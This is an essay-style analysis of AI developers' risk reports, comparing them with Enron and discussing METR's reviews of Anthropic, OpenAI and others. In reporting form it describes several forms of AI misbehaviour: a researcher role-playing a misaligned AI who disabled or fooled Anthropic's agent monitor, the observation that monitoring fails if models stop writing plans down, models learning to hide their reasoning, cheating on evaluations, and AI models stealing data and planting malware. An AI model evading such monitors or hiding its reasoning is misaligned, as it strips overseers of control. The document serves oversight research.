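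*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that, with only the public models, one could argue that there had been a single jump with the Mythos models and no lasting change of pace. The newer internal models made that argument much harder to maintain and raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's earlier system cards, to about 1.9. An outside analyst could have carefully studied every public score and still missed this.

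METR also had to estimate how much of the speed-up came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR judged that other causes had played a large role in late 2025 but that by October AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It described this estimate as substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the share.

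If Anthropic's total pace of progress had doubled and AI had supplied 80% of the increase, the pace would have been 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution, and AI would have added the other 0.8. A company in that position could truthfully say that AI alone had not doubled its pace. But the threshold in Anthropic's policy is a doubling of the total pace, with automation plausibly explaining a substantial part of it, so a figure for AI alone could make the threshold look further away than it was.

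Outsiders' forecasts of acceleration had been no higher than the company's estimate. Mowshowitz says that METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. On this evidence, the developer's published estimate was too low, but more accurate than the forecasts of well-informed people who could not see its data.

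### What METR could not show

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential material "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes forecasts for future models and, according to Mowshowitz, an analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow research.

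Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a post that Brinsa quotes via the Associated Press, he wrote that AI was accelerating the company's research but it was "hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help rival labs speed up.

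This reason is plausible, because a list of the changes that most improved Anthropic's research would be valuable to any competitor, and people who worry about the speed of AI development should not want it to spread. But a company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same reason, and readers cannot tell the two cases apart. METR reduced this problem by describing the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss and marking where redactions affected its conclusions. It did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

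The redacted evidence was not decisive either. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain. The public therefore has Anthropic's expert judgement and METR's expert judgement of it. METR has much less to gain from a reassuring answer than Anthropic does. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

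News coverage left out most of the uncertainty. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarised the finding as a company developing its systems "twice as quickly as last year", and did not mention that METR would have found a figure of 1.3 unsurprising.

### A threshold met in a share offering

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and had to tell investors about its risks. Zinner compared three versions of one paragraph in its filings with the SEC:

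- **26 October.** Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened.
- **2 November.** It added that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards. In this version it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **10 November.** It said that it had met the threshold, and removed the statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

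Anthropic said it based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

As Zinner says, both statements can be true. The card concerns one model, while the filing concerns where the company expects its research to go. The policy allows for this by covering a doubling that Anthropic will either "observe or expect". Cotra, who had read the published assessment but not the redacted evidence, had already concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

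Unlike Enron, which recorded hoped-for profits early, Anthropic used its expectations to bring forward a warning. This makes sense for a warning threshold, because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and by then the warning may be too late to use. Similarly, international accounting rules in force since 2018 require banks to record expected loan losses before any borrower misses a payment.

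A bank has to explain how it estimated those losses, but in its filing Anthropic did not name the future models it was relying on or give the size or timing of the speed-up it expected. Anthropic also kept the forecasts, along with other material, out of METR's assessment. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so people who followed only its safety documents would have missed the decision.

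Anthropic has mixed incentives when reporting a fast pace of research, which is unwelcome in a safety report but may please investors. A company selling shares might want to appear to be pulling ahead of its rivals, but it also has strong legal reasons not to hide a known risk from buyers. The change of 10 November is consistent with either motive, and also with the simplest explanation, that the company changed its mind after more evidence came in.

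### Filters that were off for eleven months

Anthropic itself disclosed its largest known error, which concerned biological weapons. In May 2025 the company began using classifiers, automatic filters that block a model's answer if it might help someone build such a weapon. But until April 2026 these filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors chat with models and rate the answers.

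The Next Web, citing the August risk report, says about 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out even those with basic technical training who wanted to build a known weapon, the group its lower weapons threshold concerns. The software setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the records of suspicious traffic, so the company could find out what had happened only by reviewing the raw transcripts.

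It had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had typed and flag harmful biological content. The search went like this:

1. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.
2. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, which left 440.
3. Of those, 378 came from deliberate exercises in which people tried to get dangerous answers. That left 62.
4. Staff read all 62, and 30 of the exercise transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

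How reassuring this is depends on how reliably the search catches misuse. If there had been two independent dangerous conversations, a search that flags 90% of such conversations would have missed both 1% of the time, and one that flags half would have missed both 25% of the time. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. That may be right, but the earlier safety claim was still incorrect, even if the contractors happened to do no harm.

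In April 2026 an outsider's tip led Anthropic to discover a related failure, in which a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. Anthropic closed the access the same day. The contractors had been able to use one of the models, Mythos Preview, without the blocking filters for about two weeks. Anthropic says that nobody took that model's weights or reached customer data.

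### Restating a verdict

Anthropic left the contractor platforms out of its February risk report. In August it raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

This resembles an accounting restatement. When an American listed company finds a material error in its published accounts, it has to correct them and, within four business days, warn investors not to rely on the old figures. Enron restated its accounts in November 2001, cutting its reported profits since 1997 by more than $500m, and filed for bankruptcy within a month.

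Accountants distinguish an error from a change of estimate. A company makes an error when it overlooks or misuses facts it could have known at the time, and it then corrects the old accounts. A change of estimate reflects newer information and affects only the current and later accounts. By this standard the filter gap was an error, because the filters were already off in February and Anthropic could have checked. Its decision in August to raise its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" was closer to a change of estimate. The company attributed the new rating to recent incidents and said its arguments probably still supported the lower one.

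Anthropic's correction describes the failure in detail but gives little information about the risk. Restated accounts show the old profit next to the new one, so readers can see how wrong the company was. But the change from "very low" to "low" could mean that the estimated risk rose by a tenth or tenfold. Anthropic also had no equivalent of the four-day rule. It closed the gap in April and published the correction in August.

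A restatement also makes people wonder what else is wrong with the accounts. Anthropic drew this inference about itself, writing that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This candid admission weakens every other rating that assumes the company's safeguards work as described.

Claude Mythos 5 also reviewed the August report before publication, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. The review, which Anthropic published, noted the conflict of interest in using a Claude model to assess Claude models. It called the section it covered candid but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticised the company for redacting an entire incident from which readers could have learned a lot about the models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms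 fair. An internal review cannot replace an independent one, but this review drew on records that most outsiders never see and identified a gap that readers could not have found themselves.

### Where outsiders have looked less

METR's reviews of Anthropic did not cover large parts of its estimates. METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and said it lacked expertise in that area. The filter gap was in that part of the report. Its two reviews of the August report cover misalignment and automated research. In one of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" and say they relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. They could therefore test the report's reasoning, but had little means of finding facts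 that Anthropic had missed.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an external review of the whole report, but it had not requested one for the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thinks it should at least request one next time.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a closer examination of one of Anthropic's safeguards, the software that watches its AI agents. A METR researcher spent weeks inside the company playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the software with modest effort. METR still concluded that current models would find this very hard, because the software would have caught the researcher almost at once if it had also seen the researcher's notes and brainstorming. This conclusion holds only as long as models have to write their plans down.

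METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The pilot examined the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might be misaligned. METR stated that the companies had made no redactions important to its conclusions other than those noted in the report. The pilot was broader than the later investigation of Anthropic but did not test the companies' claims about biology or hacking.

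OpenAI has the longest record of outside checks after Anthropic's. METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an automated review of the model's reasoning suggested the model was unlikely to be doing badly on purpose, but also found many cases of cheating. METR also drew confidence from OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" about whether the results might be misleading. Financial auditors similarly collect signed statements from managers, which are useful because a false one is hard to excuse later, but Enron's auditors relied on assurances that were false.

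METR later evaluated two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. These evaluations mostly tested what the models could do rather than reviewing OpenAI's own argument about risk. A test can show that a developer's capability estimate is about right without establishing whether the developer drew the right conclusion from it.

METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on its website as past partners in pilot risk assessments, but not xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Other evaluators may have tested xAI's models, but nobody has published a review of the company's internal risk estimates comparable to METR's work on Anthropic.

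### Late reports and missing ones

Several disputes have been about missing safety reports, which left outsiders with nothing to review. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing it as experimental, and published its model card the following month. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one in August. The public could use both models for weeks before the developers published their accounts of the dangers.

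In early 2026 critics asked where the safety evaluations were for an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think. Deep Think is a mode in which Google's model spends much more computation on a problem and explores several approaches at once. Extra computation can change a dangerous-capability result as much as new training can, so the report Google had already published for Gemini 3 Pro may not cover the mode. In the earlier worked example, ten independent attempts would raise the model's success rate from 5% to 40%, far above the 20% threshold, if the mode could recognise the right answer.

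This example shows why results for the ordinary model would not establish whether Deep Think crossed any threshold. Nobody outside Google can tell from the example whether it did. Google could have answered most of the criticism by briefly stating which tests it had repeated in the new mode and what they showed.

### More disclosure, more criticism

Most of the known mistakes in developers' risk estimates are Anthropic's. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic makes the most mistakes, because it published the survey that METR criticized in detail, showed METR the private estimate that made the public one look evasive, and disclosed the filter gap voluntarily. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

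Suppose two developers have each made ten serious mistakes. One publishes enough for outsiders to find six of them, and the other enough to find one. Critics who count what they find will think the first developer is six times as careless. If customers, journalists and regulators react to that count, the first developer has a reason to publish less next time, and the second has a reason to keep publishing little.

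A developer that wrongly reports a risk as very low has misled its readers, however much else it discloses. But the same number of mistakes should worry readers more when the company reveals little. American audit inspections partly avoid this problem because the PCAOB inspects every large audit firm, with or without the firm's consent, so a firm cannot improve its record by keeping inspectors out. METR can examine a developer's internal estimates only if the developer allows it.

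## Where does the comparison with Enron break down?

An evaluator who needs a developer's permission is like an auditor who needs a client's fee, and several writers have used Enron to warn AI companies against such arrangements. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) states that "Whoever pays the checker owns the checker." *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) attributes the failure of Enron's auditors to their lack of independence, their incentives not to criticise the company, formulaic standards, and an oversight committee that lacked expertise and resources.

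The preprint *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) comes closest to comparing safety reports with Enron's accounts. It argues that AI companies report on their own models without independent verification or personal liability for misrepresentation, and that these conditions resemble those that led to the 2002 Act. The claim about verification was already slightly overstated in February 2026. Brundage and colleagues cite METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, though Anthropic was not obliged to allow the review.

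Most other comparisons with Enron concern money. Udinmwen (2026), in *Massive AI ambitions push Big Tech deeper into hidden debt*, reports an estimate that five technology companies have $1.65 trillion of hidden debt. Landymore (2026), in *The Parallels Between Nvidia and Enron Are Starting to Get Downright Bizarre*, notes that the chipmaker Nvidia, like Enron, has used separate legal entities to finance deals, but concedes that the conduct is very different. In another article from Futurism, a banker who worked on an Enron spin-off with no clients or revenue likens OpenAI's valuation to the spin-off's. These comparisons have no bearing on whether a developer has rated its model's risk correctly.

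For safety reports, the argument from Enron needs five premises:

1. No outside price exists that could contradict the reported figure.
2. The reporter picks the assumptions.
3. The reporter gains if the figure errs in one particular direction.
4. The people who check the figure depend on the reporter.
5. Errors surface late.

If all five premises hold, reported figures will tend to err in the reporter's favour even when nobody lies, and the errors can grow large before anyone finds them. The third premise matters most, because without it there would be no particular reason for the errors to favour the reporter.

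### No price, and no agreed unit

One could object to the first premise because AI models do face a market, in which customers compare them with rivals every day. But customers are judging usefulness, and the nearest thing to a market price for catastrophic risk would be an insurance premium. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic has warned prospective investors that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

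A developer's share price can't stand in for the missing market, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* puts the company's valuation in May 2026 at $965bn. Suppose there were a 1% chance of a catastrophe that destroyed the company and did $50 trillion of damage to the world. The expected loss would be $500bn for the world but only $9.65bn for shareholders, so even perfectly informed investors would price in less than 2% of the harm. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company's prospectus has little about the risks to everyone else. Securities law requires roughly this focus on investors, so the complaint is a weak criticism of Anthropic, though it is a good reason not to read the prospectus as a report on risks to the public.

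The first premise is, if anything, truer of AI than of Enron. Enron was estimating a sum of money, and accountants agreed on what a price was. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that loss of control, self-improving AI and even weapons-related abilities lack agreed evaluation methods. An honest expert's assessment of them can therefore be very inaccurate.

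Honest errors in safety testing may also tend to make a model look safer than it is. Clerical mistakes can go either way, but weak testing misses dangerous behaviour. As Brundage and colleagues note, the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. Enron's gas price forecasts had no such built-in bias. If developers' reports turn out to have understated the danger, that alone won't show that their incentives were to blame.

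The second premise also looks stronger for AI. Enron chose its assumptions under accounting rules that others had written, while AI companies write their own safety rules and then judge themselves against them. Gallagher objects to this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. It helps that outsiders can rerun tests on released models under their own assumptions, but they may not know which assumptions to question. Lawfare describes much of the relevant information as either proprietary or tacit knowledge held by insiders.

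### Which way would a developer like to be wrong?

Enron and nearly everyone who dealt with it wanted it to report more profit, whereas an AI developer has readers who want opposite things. The clearest case is automated research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets AI that improves AI as the company's core business plan, and says Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without this ability. Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for the same ability. A high result may therefore please an investor and alarm a regulator reading the same document.

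A developer can satisfy both without changing the capability result, by reporting that its model is very powerful and its safeguards are very good. Investors, customers and regulators would all like the claim about safeguards to be true, so the third premise applies best to estimates of how well safeguards work. Anthropic's largest known error concerned a safeguard, the filters that did not run on its contractor platforms.

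**Staff equity.** Employees who own shares gain when the company's value rises. Shares worth $1m at Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380bn would have been worth about $2.4m in May, after subtracting the $65bn of new money included in the later valuation and assuming no other new shares. This gives staff a strong reason to want the company to do well, but it affects a risk rating only indirectly. Staff at Enron Energy Services earned bonuses on the modelled value of the contracts themselves, whereas a safety researcher gets no bonus for rating a risk "low" and would lose money in a scandal.

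Some AI staff also have a reason to be accurate that no Enron accountant had. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Staff who believe this have more at stake than the value of their shares. But they may also believe that their own company is safer than its rivals and must therefore keep up with them, which would make it easier to explain away an inconvenient result.

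Anthropic has tried to insulate its board from the financial motive. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), trustees with no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of its directors, who must balance profit against public benefit. However, Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

**Release races.** Competition has changed what developers promise. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic revised its policy early in 2026 so that it would no longer pause development unilaterally just because it did not yet know how to make a model safe. According to GigaLaw's *Anthropic, Facing Competition, Scales Back Safety Commitment*, this applies if a rival has released a comparable or better model. A stock market listing could add to the pressure. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under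 new pressure* suggests that analysts might consider the company slow and "too safe" if OpenAI released something stronger.

Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic kept its binding commitment while the company's value rose from $4bn to $183bn, and dropped it at $380bn. The sequence is suggestive but proves little, because the company's value was rising throughout and any later change of policy would have coincided with a higher valuation.

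The weaker promise may have led developers to report more honestly. A developer that must stop work at a threshold has a strong reason to deny having reached it, much as a bank has a reason to understate its risk if reporting more would require it to hold more capital. The developer has less to gain from denial if crossing the threshold has few consequences. In the November filing that Zinner analysed, which came after the policy had changed, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated research. That fits the explanation, but one case can't establish it.

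Developers do sometimes hold a model back. Anthropic kept its "Model 2" for internal use, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several plausible reasons: the model might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up other developers. A company that cared only about winning customers would probably have found a way to sell it, though one trying to win the research race might also have kept it internal.

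Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken precautions when their evidence about a model was inconclusive, and Enron did nothing comparable with its assets. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards before it had decided whether the model had reached the threshold that required them, saying it could no longer rule this out. That July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it said it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

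Both decisions had drawbacks, because filters against weapons also block some harmless requests and annoy paying customers. But both companies still released their products, and the safeguards let them avoid a difficult argument over whether the model had crossed the danger threshold. These cases show that a developer will treat a model as dangerous when in doubt if safeguards are ready. Delaying an important release by several months as a precaution would be much better evidence of restraint.

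Warning that a product might be dangerous can hurt the company that makes it, though cynics treat such warnings as advertising because they imply that the product is powerful. Anthropic ran a television advertisement with a burning house and rows of tombstones, and Fortune (2026) argues that it left viewers distrusting every AI company, including Anthropic. The company also warned investors that its safety stance could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It had already lost business when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, after it refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance.

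Readers disagree about whether Anthropic sounded alarmed in its prospectus. Nolan calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company trying to go public, while Mowshowitz thinks it plays the danger down "quite a lot". Both can be right, because Nolan is comparing the filing with other companies' prospectuses and Mowshowitz is comparing it with Anthropic's usual account of its mission.

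A company can also benefit from both alarm about AI in general and reassurance about the model it sells. Amodei's 10% to 25% is about AI in general and a risk rating of "low" is about a particular company's models, so they don't contradict each other. But when a company rates its own models under its own safeguards in a risk report, its motive to reassure seems stronger than its motive to frighten.

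Regulators and recruits may trust a developer more if it has a reputation for admitting mistakes. This motive for candour can counter all the others, but only if readers can recognise honesty and reward it. Fortune (2026) gives OpenAI and Anthropic credit for disclosing failures, but adds that nothing guarantees they will disclose the next one. A developer could earn the same credit by admitting small failures while hiding a large one.

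The third premise therefore doesn't hold as simply for AI developers as it did for Enron. Developers have reasons to make a model look more capable and reasons to make it look less capable, though most of their motives favor reporting that its safeguards work.

### More will and less power

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites strong evidence from social science that auditors are less independent when the company they audit selects and pays them. Andersen depended on Enron's fees, but METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic and published findings that embarrassed the company. The fourth premise therefore fails on payment in this case, which is the best documented.

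But an evaluator can depend on a company in other ways. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators who work under confidential, one-off contracts, depend on the company's goodwill for access, and rarely get more than a few weeks, while certification in aviation takes months. They wrote this in January 2026, before METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data, which is still unusual.

An evaluator has less power over a developer than Andersen had over Enron. Enron needed an auditor's signature on its accounts, so Andersen could have caused a crisis and stopped the company by refusing to sign, but it didn't use that power. A developer that loses its evaluator loses some credibility but can usually release the model anyway. METR's power is mainly the power to publish, which it has used.

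### What would prove a risk estimate wrong?

In March 2001, Bethany McLean of Fortune published "Is Enron Overpriced?" Marketplace's *Looking back at Enron's collapse, 25 years later* (2026) recounts that many Wall Street analysts shrugged when she asked them how Enron made its money. Enron went bankrupt nine months later. McLean could ask a damaging question without seeing Enron's models because profits eventually have to turn into cash. The fifth premise was true of Enron for only some years.

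An estimate of catastrophic risk may never face such a test. Suppose each year independently carries the same chance of a catastrophe.

| True chance of a catastrophe each year | Chance of ten years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 90.4% |
| 5% | 59.9% |
| 10% | 34.9% |

A developer that reported an annual risk of 0.1% when the true risk was 1% would still have a 90% chance of going ten years without an incident. After those ten years, a reader who had initially thought the two figures equally likely would still give the higher one a 48% chance. Ruling out an annual risk of 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without an incident. A bank's value-at-risk estimate, by contrast, can be meaningfully tested within a year.

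Even 300 years would not be enough in practice, because developers replace their models every few months and each new model may carry a different risk. A catastrophe in the first year would raise the same reader's estimate from 50% to 91%.

The best reply is that public incidents can still show parts of the estimate to be wrong. The *Anthropic Risk Report* review explains that Anthropic breaks down the risk from misaligned models into the probability that a problem occurs, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would not prevent. Mowshowitz accepts the arithmetic, "if you could measure these things". If a developer assumes that its safeguards prevent 99% of the harm, and an incident shows that they prevent only 90%, the remaining share rises from 1% to 10%. The estimated risk then rises tenfold, even though no catastrophe has occurred.

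Fortune describes one incident in which AI models stole data and another in which they planted malware, and says nobody detected either at the time. These near misses are the closest thing AI has to a contract that fails to pay. They test whether the safeguards work and whether the developer notices when they don't. They provide much less evidence about how much harm a worse failure would do, which may be the most uncertain factor.

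Outsiders can test a developer's capability estimates as soon as the model is on sale. If the developer exaggerates how well its model writes software, customers will find out within weeks, far sooner than Enron's customers could have exposed a forecast for year fifteen. Release exposes understated dangers less reliably, because customers will complain about a model that is weaker than promised, but someone who finds it unexpectedly good at helping with weapons may have every reason to keep quiet. Customers also cannot test models that stay inside the company.

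### Fraud, bad news and secrets

Fastow pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and in 2006 a jury convicted Skilling and Kenneth Lay, Enron's chairman, of fraud. (Lay died before sentencing, and a judge vacated his conviction.) No court has made a comparable finding about an AI developer's safety reports. Because much of Enron's overstatement came from sham deals, which have no obvious counterpart in a safety report, its size is no guide to how far off a developer's estimates might be. The comparison may still suggest which way those estimates are likely to err.

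Outside checks should also be more useful for AI developers than they were for Enron, because no fraud has been proven against the developers. Brundage and colleagues observe that financial audits have a weak record of catching deliberate deception, and that catching it takes unusually deep access. Honest errors are easier to find because the people who made them will usually help.

Enron worked hard to keep bad news out of its accounts, whereas Anthropic volunteered a good deal of it in August. Besides the security lapses, the *Anthropic Risk Report* review lists the company's disclosures that it had trained directly on misaligned behaviour in a production run and had exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading. The second disclosure is significant because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing, and much of the company's case for low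 risk relies on reading that reasoning.

Developers also have a better excuse for secrecy than Enron did. The details of a test of what a model knows about biological weapons might help someone build one, which is a worse outcome than the help Enron's discount rates might have given its competitors. Brundage and colleagues accept that such dangers justify some omissions, but think they fall far short of explaining all the gaps in present reporting. A developer can withhold the questions in a weapons test and still publish how many attempts it allowed the model.

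### Lessons from Enron's culture

Winecoff (2024), in *What Today's AI Companies Can Learn from the Fall of Enron*, treats Enron as a lesson in how to run a company rather than how to value an asset. Winecoff blames a culture that prized competition and risk-taking at the expense of managing risk. Enron's 1998 annual report listed "respect" and "integrity" among the company's values, but employees who questioned the accounting met indifference or retaliation. Winecoff recommends that AI companies turn their principles into procedures, protect internal critics, reward work on risk, give risk teams authority, and hire people who don't all think alike.

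None of this depends on valuation. It would all apply to a company whose assets had quoted prices, or to one that published no risk estimates. Winecoff's advice about auditors is also mostly independent of valuation. Andersen's staff celebrated birthdays in the office with Enron's and went on holiday with them, which would have been a bad idea however Enron valued its assets. The lesson that does depend on valuation is to compare profit with cash, and it has no close equivalent for catastrophic risk.

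Winecoff offers little evidence that AI companies have Enron's culture. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, wrote that the company's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat", according to Fortune. Leike had seen the company from the inside, but he left for a competitor. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimates that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Headcounts are hard to interpret because engineers who train models also make decisions that affect safety. Elon Musk has said that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. Mowshowitz calls this "bonkers", but agrees that the people who build capabilities are partly in the safety department.

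Boeing may be a better comparison than Enron. American regulators delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39% of those employees perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. An AI company could ask the people who write its risk reports the same questions and publish the percentages without revealing anything about its models.

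## Who could check a developer's estimates, and on what terms?

METR has no legal power to inspect an AI company. Like most other outsiders who see a developer's internal data, it reviews the developer's estimates on terms agreed between them. The value of the check depends largely on four of those terms: what the checker may see, who pays, who controls what the public reads, and what happens if the developer's report is false.

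The dispute over Anthropic's research speed is a useful test for any proposed check. In its public August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", though in the private version it called a larger speed-up plausible. The public learned of the difference from METR 83 days later. With a better check, the public would have learned of the doubt in the August report, or at least sooner than it did.

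### METR's terms with Anthropic

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The companies do give it free use of their models, which METR says it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a company ended this free use, METR would have to pay for some of its ordinary work. It could probably afford to, since METR's *Updates* page reports that donors committed about $71m in the six months to August 2026. Losing access to unreleased models and internal records would harm METR more, because no donor can replace that access.

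METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions in the eleven-week assessment of Anthropic's research, but Brinsa notes that the company could decline individual requests. METR's access has since widened. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now work in the company's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

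Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It has also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. SecureBio should help with the biological risks that METR said it lacked the expertise to review. Accenture meets Anthropic's criterion less clearly, because in December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to large companies. Accenture is too large to depend on that business the way Andersen's Houston office depended on Enron, but some of its staff now sell the product that their colleagues evaluate.

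Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions, as EconoTimes emphasises. In the November assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed information, and whether any finding depended significantly on it.

Without that second right, a reader might take a heavily redacted report for a complete one. The right has limits, though, because METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

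Some earlier terms were stricter. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication, which amounted to a veto. Suppose an evaluator's conclusion rests on ten pieces of evidence, and the company objects to publishing six. With a veto, the company can block the whole report. Under Anthropic's terms, the evaluator still publishes its conclusion, the other four pieces and a note about the six, but the missing evidence can make the conclusion difficult to verify.

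A company can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, METR compared an unredacted report with the cuts planned for the public version. Two months later, it reviewed the account of automated research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions, but the account relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. Readers can see from a black bar that something is missing, but they can't tell when a sentence has been reworded. METR could see that the August wording was overconfident only because it had both versions.

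Anthropic's technical staff can make the same comparison when the company circulates an unredacted report among them, as it did in April. They are well placed to spot a misleading summary, but they owe the company confidentiality and often own its shares. The company's trust has a role in approving outside reviewers. This resembles the Sarbanes–Oxley rule that independent directors hire the auditor, and makes it harder for the managers who wrote a report to choose a lenient reviewer.

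### Is METR independent enough?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. METR says on its website that it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses any that remain. Readers who know about a conflict can give a finding less weight, but they have no way of knowing how much less.

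METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic on a matter the company cared about, which is some evidence that friendship doesn't keep it from criticizing the company. But friendship might still lead an evaluator not to pursue some questions, and a published criticism can't rule that out.

The point about authority is the strongest of the three. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, and the supervisor can order it to hold more capital. Anthropic could end METR's access and go on releasing models. Legal power isn't enough on its own, since the German banks reported low default probabilities from models that supervisors had approved. But if inspectors had that power, a developer couldn't end an inspection because it disliked the findings.

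### What other developers and governments have agreed to

The four companies in METR's pilot assessment in early 2026 let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved the use of non-public evidence. Companies may agree more readily to a joint report than to an individual one, because readers can't always tell which company has a particular weakness. That also makes a joint report less useful for checking any one company's estimates.

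OpenAI has since given METR closer access for a narrower purpose. METR reports that in October one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing its gpt-oss models, and published its recommendations together with OpenAI's follow-up. Publishing both is a useful term to copy, because readers can see whether the company acted on the advice.

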